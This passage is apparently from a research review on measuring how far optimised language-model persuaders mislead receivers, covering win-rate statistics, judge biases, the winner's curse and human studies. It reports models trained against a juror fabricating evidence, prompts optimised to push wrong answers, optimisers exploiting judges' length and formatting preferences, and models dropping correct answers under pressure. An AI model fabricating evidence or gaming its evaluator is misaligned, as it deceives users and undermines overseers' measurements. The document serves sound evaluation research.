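Suppose a case has 15 items of evidence and six of them help the prosecution. A prosecutor that has used all six can raise the juror's belief further only by arguing better from them or by inventing a seventh. If the juror gives an invented item as much weight as a real one, the prosecutor earns the same reward for it and can invent as many as it likes. Training against the stubborn juror made prosecutors fabricate more often than training against the neutral one. The stubborn juror was instructed to demand specific, corroborated proof, which a fabricated document appears to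 provide.

Legitimate arguments also persuade people. In Reedi and colleagues' DebateQD run, deceptive prompts overtook reasoned ones only at the end. Wei and colleagues analysed courtroom strategies and found that logical appeals, anchoring (setting a reference point early), misrepresentation and invention all correlated with larger shifts in belief. Because these strategies often occur together, an evaluator would have to insert a fabrication into an otherwise identical speech to measure what it adds.

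Reinforcement learning can also reduce deception if the reward is designed for that. *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models*, the project page for the research behind the house-selling and nutrition tasks, reports 77.6% less deceptive behaviour in models trained this way than in other instruction-tuned models.

If persuaders add true facts because this is easier than inventing claims, that is little reassurance when the assigned answer is wrong. On a political issue, a persuader can find true facts for either side, so it can add a great deal of information before it needs to invent any. A wrong quiz answer has few true facts in its favour. The argument for Mercury uses up the best of them in three sentences, and a persuader under pressure to say more would soon have to mislead or fabricate.

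Two changes to the Old Bailey experiment would test this explanation. One is to let the juror see the full evidence list during training. If fabrication is rewarded only because the juror can't check it, the prosecutor should switch to selective quotation and strained inference. The other is to use questions with a reliable answer key and assign the persuader the right answer half the time. If fabrication grew just as fast when the persuader argued for the right answer, for which true evidence is plentiful, a shortage of true evidence could not be the cause.

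## Measuring the gain with win rates

Researchers who optimise a persuader's prompt or weights often report the gain as a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the optimised version wins. The share of readers who end up with wrong answers is a separate measurement, and a high win rate is not evidence that it has risen.

### Win rate, persuasion rate and flip rate

To measure a win rate, the evaluator takes two texts that defend the same assigned answer, one written under each prompt, and asks a comparison judge which is more convincing. Over *n* comparisons,

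win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / *n*

The persuasion and flip rates come from a receiver, who sees only one text at a time:

persuasion rate = (questions on which the receiver ends at the assigned wrong answer) / (all questions)

flip rate = (questions first answered correctly on which the receiver ends at the assigned wrong answer) / (questions first answered correctly)

A win rate compares two prompts directly, and 50% means neither is ahead. Persuasion and flip rates describe one prompt at a time, so the gain is the difference between the optimised prompt's rate and the baseline's.

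A prompt can win every comparison without improving the persuasion rate or the flip rate. Suppose a receiver answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and never changes those answers, but accepts whatever answer the text proposes on the 60 it gets wrong. Any prompt will then have a persuasion rate of 30% and a flip rate of zero. A judge may still prefer the optimised prompt's text on all 200 questions because it is clearer, which gives a win rate of 100%.

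A poor argument may also be very effective. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. When the first answer was right, a challenge containing the other model's full reasoning changed the model's answer 45% of the time on average. A single sentence stating what the answer should be, without reasons, changed it 76% of the time. A judge comparing the two texts would be unlikely to choose the single sentence as the better argument.

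Kim and Khashabi also showed the models their own answer and the conflicting one side by side, and asked which was more accurate. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned correct answers 80% of the time when challenged in conversation and 43% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o-mini abandoned them less often in conversation (27%) than in the comparison (36%). A result from one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict the result in the other, even with the same model and argument.

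### Controls for a fair comparison

Several things besides the quality of the argument can decide a comparison. The table lists the usual controls.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | Shows each pair twice, with the texts in opposite positions | A preference for the first or second position |
| Swapped sides | In a debate, has each prompt argue for each answer | An advantage from getting the answer that is easier to defend |
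| Equal length | Enforces one word limit and checks the average lengths | Credit for writing more |
| Equal compute | Allows both prompts the same number of drafts and the same reasoning budget | Credit for trying more often |
| Hidden labels | Removes the names of prompts and models | The judge's expectations about which text should be better |
| A rule for ties | Decides before the test how to count ties and contradictory verdicts | The freedom to choose whichever rule gives the best result |
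| Repeated sampling | Generates several texts per question under each prompt | The luck of a single draft |

Swapping sides matters only in a debate, because there are no sides to swap when both prompts defend the same wrong answer. In a debate, the evaluator should report a separate win rate for each side. An average over both sides, such as the one Reedi and colleagues use, can hide how well a prompt defends wrong answers.

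The rule for ties can noticeably change the reported win rate. For example, a judge might compare 200 pairs and have a real preference on 120, favouring the optimised text on 84 of them. On the other 80, it picks whichever text comes first. If the optimised text always comes first, its win rate is 82%. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the 80 contradictory verdicts. Counting each as a tie worth half a win gives a win rate of 62%, and dropping them gives 70%. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) counts contradictory verdicts as ties. This is the more cautious choice, because dropping them leaves only the pairs on which the judge had a clear preference. Under either rule, readers need the number of ties to interpret the win rate.

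Sampling several explanations per question makes each question's result more reliable, but ten explanations for each of 20 questions are not 200 independent results, since an easy question will tend to produce ten successes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard error bars were too narrow when questions came in related groups and the calculation ignored this. The simplest remedy is to average the results for each question first and treat each average as one result. Questions about the same story, as in QuALITY, need similar treatment.

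### What sways a model judge

An optimiser can raise its score by exploiting the judge's biases. Recent studies have found that model judges favour certain lengths, positions and formats, but the size of each bias varies greatly between studies.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 news articles and four model judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%. Some of the advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, provides a cleaner test by using pairs that people had rated as ties. When a model judge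 chose a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer text 68.7% of the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found little or no preference for longer answers in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, compared with about 0.25 in the experiment on summaries before the lengths were equalised. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions for the judges and warn against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere. Soumik showed five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

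Asking a model for a certain length is not enough to control it. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within a tenth of the target length, depending on the model. The researchers had a program count the words and send each draft back until it fitted.

Estimates of position bias differ even more, partly because the tests measure different things. Soumik gave judges two identical texts, allowed ties, and found almost no preference for either position. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers. Their least biased judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose each position almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Zarei and colleagues used closely matched summaries and allowed no ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The judges usually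 favoured the summary printed next to the article, so the prompt's layout largely determined which position had the advantage.

The closely matched summaries are probably the most relevant case for prompt optimisation, where the two texts often come from the same model and defend the same answer. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they find little difference in quality. Having the judge assess the texts criterion by criterion first, and allowing it to declare a tie, reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

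Running the judge repeatedly in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly across runs, but it was also the most position-biased of the 21 judges.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. He paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. An optimiser could start exploiting this preference within a few rounds and produce a large gain without improving the arguments. Removing the formatting from both texts prevents this.

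Because these estimates vary so much, evaluators have to test the judge they are using. A small set of pairs that differ in only one respect is enough to reveal a strong bias. For example, an evaluator can compare a baseline explanation with a padded copy, or with a copy split into bullet points. If the padded copy wins 65% of the time, and an optimised prompt that also produces longer texts wins 66%, the result is little evidence that the prompt made the explanations more persuasive.

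*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows by simulation that when a judge stands in for people, ordinary significance tests on its raw scores can produce many false positives, even if it agrees closely with human raters. To correct the result, people can label a random sample of the pairs. Suppose the judge gives the optimised prompt a win rate of 66% on all the pairs. On the random sample, the judge gives it 65% and people give it 55%. The simplest correction subtracts the 10-point difference, leaving 56%. The error bar must also include the uncertainty in the human sample. A model receiver doesn't need this correction if the claim is only about that model, because its answer is the outcome of interest.

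### An example with 200 questions

Suppose an evaluator compares an optimised prompt with its baseline on 200 held-out questions. The judge gives the same verdict whichever text comes first, so there are no ties. It picks the optimised prompt's text on 132 questions, which is a win rate of 66%.

The usual error bar relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The approximation also fails completely at the extremes. If a receiver resists all of 30 arguments, the approximation gives a persuasion rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. The *Wilson interval*, which both Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo recommend for a single rate, runs from 0% to about 11%. For an observed rate *p* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence,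 it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.66 and *n* = 200, this gives 59% to 72%. The optimised prompt is clearly ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

A win rate *w* between two prompts can also be expressed as an Elo gap:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(*w* / (1 − *w*))

*w* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A win rate of 66% corresponds to a gap of about 115 Elo points, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 65 and 166. For two prompts, the conversion adds no information. Elo becomes useful when many prompts have been compared against different opponents, because it puts them on one scale. It assumes that a single number can describe each prompt's strength, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zarei and colleagues found such cycles among summaries in at most 1.7% of the cases in which the judge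 was consistent enough to check, but persuasion strategies might produce more.

DebateQD's 132-point lead over StaticGen converts to a win rate of about 68% by the second formula. This figure is only indicative, even if the two sets of ratings share a scale, because the formula applies to individual prompts and the lead is a gap between group averages. Suppose half the prompts in one group are rated 344 and half 744, an average of 544, and their opponents are all rated 412. The weaker half would win about 40% of the time and the stronger half 87%, which averages to 64%. DebateQD's ratings also use the judge's probabilities, so the converted figure is not the share of debates won.

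To find out whether the optimised prompt misleads the receiver more often, the evaluator shows the receiver explanations from each prompt separately, using the same 200 questions. The baseline misleads the receiver on 60 questions and the optimised prompt on 90, so the persuasion rate rises from 30% to 45%.

| | Optimised prompt misleads | Optimised prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline misleads | 45 | 15 | 60 |
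| Baseline fails | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The gain of 15 points comes entirely from the questions on which the prompts had different results: 45 where only the optimised prompt succeeded, minus 15 where only the baseline did. The other 140 questions cancel out. For paired yes/no results like these, Arawjo recommends the *Bonett–Price interval*. It adds one to each of the two counts and two to the number of questions, giving *b* = 16/202 and *c* = 46/202. The interval is then

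(*c* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √[(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²) / 202]

or about 7.5 to 22 points. The matching significance test, McNemar's, asks how often a fair coin would split 60 questions at least as unevenly as 45 to 15. The answer is about once in 10,000 tries.

The totals of 60 and 90 are not enough to calculate this interval. If the optimised prompt had succeeded on every question the baseline did and on 30 others, the interval would run from 10 to 20 points. If the two prompts had never succeeded on the same question, it would run from 3 to 27. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give roughly 6 to 24. A report that gives only the two persuasion rates therefore leaves out information readers need, even though the evaluator has it.

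(Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute.)

The flip rate also requires counting the questions the receiver answered correctly before reading anything. Say there were 160. If the baseline moved the receiver to the assigned answer on 40 of them and the optimised prompt did so on 68, the flip rate rose from 25% to 42.5%. The remaining successes, 20 for the baseline and 22 for the optimised prompt, were on questions the receiver had already got wrong, where the optimised prompt was hardly better.

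### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

The calculations so far apply to a prompt chosen before the test. An optimiser instead keeps the prompt with the highest of many noisy scores, which biases that score upward. Researchers call this bias the *winner's curse*, or selection inflation.

If 20 prompts are all exactly as good as the baseline, each has a true win rate of 50%. When each is scored on 50 comparisons, the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or about 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will appear to win about 63% of the time. With 200 comparisons per prompt, it would still appear to win almost 57%.

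Usually some prompts really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that is not. If the measured scores are spread around their average with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *h*² of their variance comes from real differences between the prompts, then on average

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

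Here κ is the expected maximum for the number of candidates, about 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. Suppose the true quality of the 20 prompts and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and half of their variance comes from real differences in quality. The winner will score almost 19 points above the average prompt, but only about half of that lead will reappear on new questions.

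The formula assumes fresh questions for each round, but most optimisers reuse the same ones. Hu and Tang measured the effect of this reuse in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a revision if its score improved. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. The gap fell to 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. With 16 validation questions, established optimisers also reported larger gains than they achieved on held-out questions, by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser.

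Sometimes chance could explain the whole gain. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments and measured each prompt's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt, but chance alone would give the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7 points.

To estimate that chance gain, they randomly resampled the test questions thousands of times. For each resample, they calculated every prompt's gain over the starting prompt and subtracted its gain on the full test, leaving only noise. They then recorded the largest value among the 36 prompts. The average of these maxima is the gain to expect from the highest-scoring prompt if none is really better than the starting prompt. An evaluator can do the same with stored persuasion results, without further model calls.

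### New questions and new receivers

Testing on held-out questions removes the inflation. The evaluator finishes the search, freezes the winning prompt, and tests it and the baseline on questions that had no influence on the choice, so the prompt's luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the 200-question example, the margin of error was about 7 points, and halving it would take roughly four times as many questions.

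A held-out set works only if the evaluator uses it once. Trying five winners on it and reporting the best repeats the selection on a smaller scale. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, avoided this by measuring the baseline on the held-out data before the search began and running a single candidate on that data at the end. Gains of 5 to 7 points on the 20 consultations used to accept prompts did not appear on 47 new ones.

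Even a clean held-out test covers only one prompt from one search. A second search with a different random seed might find a better prompt or none at all, so the evaluator needs to repeat the whole search several times to claim that an optimiser generally improves persuasion. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. It starts from the shortlist of prompts left after a search and a fixed rule for reporting a result from it, and estimates their performance with an error bar that allows for the selection.

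Testing a prompt on new questions doesn't show whether it depends on one particular receiver. Marchenko and Somov had four prompts that produced statistically significant gains on the initially worst group with Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. None of the gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and some turned into significant losses. Luck in selecting the prompts can't explain the losses, because it would only make the gains shrink towards zero on retesting. The search had evidently fitted the prompts to Gemma.

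That task was classification, but the same problem can arise at least as easily in persuasion, because optimisation favours whatever exploits the receiver's weaknesses. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, show how much a persuader's score can depend on the receiver. They had OpenAI's o3 try to win support for one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. Against a bot that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew and valued. When the receivers were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 was told what the receivers knew and valued.

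An evaluator should therefore hold out questions and at least one receiver, preferably from a different developer. The comparison judge used in the search shouldn't decide the final win rate. If the prompt gains 15 points against the original receiver and 3 against the new one, the first figure is evidence of a weakness in one model, and the second is an estimate of how far the prompt's advantage extends. Some trained persuaders have kept part of their advantage against new receivers.

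### Which baseline to beat

The same optimised prompt can have a large or a negligible gain depending on what it is compared with.

The weakest comparison is with a bare assertion of the wrong answer. Beating it shows that the explanation adds something beyond naming the answer, but not that the optimiser helped, since an untuned prompt might do as well. The result also depends heavily on how the assertion is worded. Kim and Khashabi's confident sentence flipped 76% of right answers, but only 16% flipped when they presented the same letter neutrally and asked the model to assess it. Explanations that flip 45% would beat the neutral form but lose to the confident one.

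A win over a plain prompt, the usual baseline, supports the claim that optimisation improved on an untuned instruction. But much of that gain may come from fixes a person could have made in minutes, such as telling the persuader not to concede. The evaluator can test this by comparing the optimised prompt with one hand-tuned by someone with the same training questions and a fixed amount of time. Marchenko and Somov included a simpler version of this control. They wrote eleven variants of the starting prompt, changing only the line about what to do in doubtful cases, to see how much changing the strictness would achieve. In a persuasion test, the equivalent might be one added line telling the persuader to use its full word allowance. A win over the best such edit is evidence that the search found something less obvious.

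The most demanding comparison is with best-of-N sampling using the same number of model calls. A prompt search is run once, whereas best-of-N needs extra calls for every new question. Testing 100 prompts on 200 questions takes 40,000 calls, with one to write each explanation and one to score it. The same number of calls would allow the plain prompt about 20 scored drafts per question for 1,000 new questions, but only one for 20,000. An optimised prompt that loses to best-of-20 may therefore still be the better choice for a large test. If the optimised prompt wins with the same number of calls, that is evidence that the search was worthwhile for that number of questions, though not necessarily for fewer.

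These baselines don't show whether the prompt is especially good at defending wrong answers. Testing that requires running the correct-side control with both the baseline and the optimised prompt. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the confident sentence moved models to the proposed answer 93% of the time when the model's first answer was wrong and the challenge was right, and 76% of the time when the challenge was wrong. The models usually yielded in both cases, with only a modest preference for the correct answer.

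### A minimum reporting standard

Norman and colleagues propose a short protocol for validating a model judge: correct its agreement with people for chance, swap the order of the texts, repeat the runs, and use at least two different benchmarks. A claim about an optimised persuader also depends on the search, the receiver and the baseline, so its report should include at least the following:

- The objective used in the search, the number of prompts tried, the number of questions used to choose between them, and the total number of model calls.
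- The exact versions and settings of the persuader, receiver and judge, and which of them took part in the search.
- The win rate on held-out questions, with its interval, the number of ties and the rule for counting them.
- The share of verdicts that changed when the texts swapped places.
- The average length of the texts under each prompt, their formatting, and the judge's measured bias towards each.
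- Persuasion and flip rates for both prompts, with the number of questions behind each rate.
- The four paired counts, from which a reader can calculate the gain and its interval.
- The same results for at least one receiver that played no part in the search.
- Results for no text, a bare assertion with its exact wording, a plain prompt, a hand-tuned prompt and best-of-N at equal cost.
- The correct-side control for both prompts.
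- Refusals and concessions under each prompt, and the gain on questions where the persuader complied with both.
- The number of complete searches, including any that failed to produce a better prompt.

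## Testing whether people are misled as well

A prompt can pass all of these checks with only language models as receivers. An evaluator has to test it on people to find out whether it misleads them too, because language models are poor at predicting which arguments will change a person's mind.

### How well models predict people

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections, and mark the replies that changed their view. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair made up of two replies to the same post, only one of which had changed the poster's view. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply on its own. The models were right on 54% to 59% of replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement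 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.18 (GPT-5.5).

Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each label records one person's reaction and a second person might not have predicted it any better. Chen and colleagues did not test that. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people shown the same pair of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one only 56% of the time, while a model judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. If everyone judges independently and equally reliably, 56% agreement between two people means that each sides with the majority about two thirds of the time, so the model was about as good a judge as one more person. But these people chose the better of two arguments, whereas the Reddit posters reported a change of mind, which is closer to what a persuasion rate measures.

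The models in the Reddit comparison also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so replacing a single model judge with a panel of models would still leave much of the error.

Models and people shared the strongest cues, both favouring longer replies and replies with links. But replies that used words absent from the original post did better with people and worse with models (odds ratios of 1.15 and 0.91, where 1 means no effect). Definite words such as "certainly" helped slightly with people and had no clear effect on models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, but there were only about 60 such replies. Formatting had nearly the same estimated effect on people and models (odds ratios of 1.06 and 1.05), which hardly supports Chen and colleagues' description of models as more responsive to it. Only the estimate for models was statistically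 significant, probably because eight models supplied more judgements.

The role given to a model mattered more than any of these cues. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, and about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. An evaluator who uses a model to stand in for a human receiver could get very different persuasion rates by rewording the role.

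These were opinions, and people may respond differently to arguments about facts. Still, an optimiser guided by a model judge might learn to reuse the question's wording, which this evidence suggests would make its explanations less persuasive to human readers.

### Trust in right and wrong explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested explanations for known wrong answers on people. They varied four dimensions of how an explanation was framed:

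- **Reasoning:** a plain rationale or one of six alternatives, such as an analogy, a step-by-step derivation or a what-if case.
- **Evidence:** citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or neither.
- **Tone:** neutral, flattering or empathetic.
- **Format:** plain text, or visual emphasis such as bullet points and tables.

This makes 126 combinations, although equations appeared only with mathematics and logic questions. Llama-3.3-70B wrote explanations for right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. Two small models then voted on whether each explanation followed its assigned framing, and one of them rated how much a lay reader would trust the answer. The researchers discarded the lowest-rated explanations and those with hallucinated reasoning.

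The participants were 205 people from a US university and the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw 40 questions, each with a proposed answer and an explanation. The proposed answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether the reason for their rating was the explanation, their confidence in the answer, their attitude to AI, or something else.

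The main measure is the *trust miscalibration gap*, which in this experiment amounts to

gap = (mean trust when the answer is wrong) − (mean trust when the answer is right)

A person who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap. In the 65% of trials where people said the explanation had decided their rating, mean trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of −0.06. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on an explanation can't detect that the answer is wrong.

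The 0.06-point difference in trust was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that trust was equal. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.18 in favour of right ones. That is narrow for a seven-point scale, so a large difference in these trials is unlikely.

The choice of trials is a more serious problem. Across all trials, the published averages come to 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones, a highly significant difference of about 0.37. People who credited their own knowledge rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. People who recognise an answer are likely to give that as their reason, so an analysis limited to explanation-driven trials leaves out many cases where people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

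Participants also did not answer the questions themselves. On the sample screen in the paper, they are asked how much they trust an explanation of how food stays out of the larynx. The explanation is that the epiglottis moves upward like a smart lid, with a well-known physiology textbook cited in support, but the epiglottis actually folds down over the airway. A participant could give this text a 5 for clarity and still choose another answer, so the experiment yields no persuasion rate or flip rate.

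The experiment also leaves open how much the framing contributed. The paper's formal definition compares a framed explanation for a wrong answer with an unframed one, but in the experiment the explanations for right answers were framed too. The gap therefore measures how trust differed between right and wrong answers. Showing an effect of framing would require comparing it with the gap for plain explanations. In separate comparisons of trust ratings, citations and statistics earned more trust than unsupported reasoning in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or empathy.

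The ranking of whole combinations is much less reliable. The top combination pairs step-by-step reasoning with citations and has a gap of +0.91. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination had about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. Assuming individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, chance alone would give the best of 126 equally good combinations a gap of roughly +0.9, about 1.3 points above the average of −0.37. This is another case of the winner's curse, so the top combination needs testing on new people before an evaluator adopts it.

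The results for difficulty are more convincing. On easy questions, people trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (4.98 against 3.69). On hard ones, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 against 4.53). They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, and much less in mathematics, history and law. The average gap in trust therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and a test of questions that nobody can check will make almost any explanation look dangerous.

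### What an explanation adds to a bare answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison that Fan and colleagues lacked. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise each rating. One group saw only a label calling the headline true or false, while the other also got an explanation. Both groups received some honest and some deceptive feedback.

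A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. In Ni's experiment with a language model, most of the errors were due to the argument instead. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but an evaluator can't assume that an argument matters as much to people as it does to a model.

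The explanations came from GPT-3, which was already outdated when the paper appeared. Danry and colleagues classified each explanation as valid if its conclusion followed from its premises, and invalid otherwise. Invalid explanations were 0.35 points less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines. For true headlines, the estimated effect of validity was similar in size but not statistically significant.

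Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used 100 commonsense questions that people should be able to judge for themselves. They took the official answer and one wrong answer to each question, and had GPT-4o argue that each answer was plausible and then that it was implausible. Five people rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study.

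| Change in mean human rating | Social questions: wrong answer | Social questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | +0.47 | −0.26 | +0.45 | −0.44 |
| Argument against it | −0.49 | −1.39 | −0.45 | −1.08 |
| Both arguments | +0.05 | −0.75 | −0.17 | −0.65 |

Arguing for a right answer made people rate it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending an obvious answer as only "plausible" understates how good it is and creates doubt. Part of the drop could also come from comparing two groups of raters recruited for separate studies. If the newer group used the ends of the scale less, high ratings would fall and low ones would rise, as they do in the first row. That difference in scale use can't explain why arguments for and against wrong answers had opposite effects. Those two conditions can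 be compared without using the older ratings, and they differ by 0.9 to 1 point.

In parallel tests on 17 models, none newer than early 2025, arguments for wrong answers raised the average rating by 0.8 to 1 point, about twice as much as for people. Arguments for right answers also raised the models' ratings. Using these models to estimate the effect on people would have overstated it for wrong answers and got its direction wrong for right answers.

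In both experiments, arguments against the truth had larger effects than arguments for a falsehood. Xu and colleagues similarly found that denying the right answer worked better than asserting a specific wrong one in most of the language models they tested. Part of the reason is that ratings near the top of a scale have more room to drop. But a persuader prompted to attack the right answer may also mislead more people than one prompted only to praise the assigned answer. In the commonsense experiment, wrong answers presented with a supporting argument still averaged below 3 ("plausible"), about a point lower than right answers with the same kind of support. People became less sure, but the ratings don't show that many would have chosen the wrong answer.

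### Whether the truth has an advantage

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison. A simpler explanation than deception being more persuasive is that people who start out mostly right have more room to move towards error. If someone rates a true headline 4 out of 5, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three.

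A quiz experiment can allow for this. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions about trivia, common illusions and future events, and earned money for correct answers. One group of 180 worked alone. Two groups of 354 each chatted during the quiz, one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with human persuaders, who earned money for each success. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

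| | Chose the persuader's answer, right side | Chose the persuader's answer, wrong side | Accuracy, right side | Accuracy, wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuaders | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

(With two options, the first and third columns should match. They differ by 6 or 7 points, so small differences in this table deserve little weight.)

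When Claude argued for wrong answers, its persuasion rate was 45.7%, but about 30% of answers were wrong without any persuader. Claude increased errors by 15.1 percentage points, almost twice the 7.8 points for human persuaders. When it argued for correct answers, it raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

Persuasion towards wrong answers had the larger effect in percentage points, but there were also more right answers to change. If all the movement was in the persuader's direction, Claude talked people out of 15.1 of the 70.2 percentage points of right answers, or about 22%, and 12.2 of the 29.8 points of wrong answers, or about 41%. For human persuaders, the figures were 11% and 26%. By this measure, persuasion towards the truth was roughly twice as effective as persuasion towards falsehood. In first conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model also succeeded more often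 when it was right (82% of cases) than when it was wrong (60%).

The advantage was not enough to make the persuader useful. Averaged over both sides, accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, compared with 70% when people answered alone. As in any consultancy with randomly assigned sides, people had to discount the bad advice to gain from the good.

In a second study, accuracy fell similarly, from 75.3% to 57.8%, when DeepSeek v3 argued for wrong answers. The study recruited no new human persuaders, so DeepSeek was compared with those from the first study. It was significantly more persuasive than they were for wrong answers, but not overall.

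Liu and colleagues examined whether Claude's writing style explained its lead. Its messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for people's. When they analysed five features together, only the use of words such as "completely" and "totally" still explained a small but significant part of the lead, about 1.4 percentage points. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive, so they are at most a minor part of the explanation.

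### Experience with the persuader, and independent research

People remember earlier questions, whereas a model receiver normally starts each one afresh. Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. Almost all of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Similar experiences with human persuaders made no difference. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount the model.

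Trust also fell in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, but only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. Participants never learned which ones were wrong, and some of the decline may have been fatigue. The paper reports a much steeper fall, to about 2, after participants "detected" ten wrong answers in a row. But it counts any trust rating of 3 or below as a detection, so the people who reach a run of ten are mostly those who distrust the answers in general.

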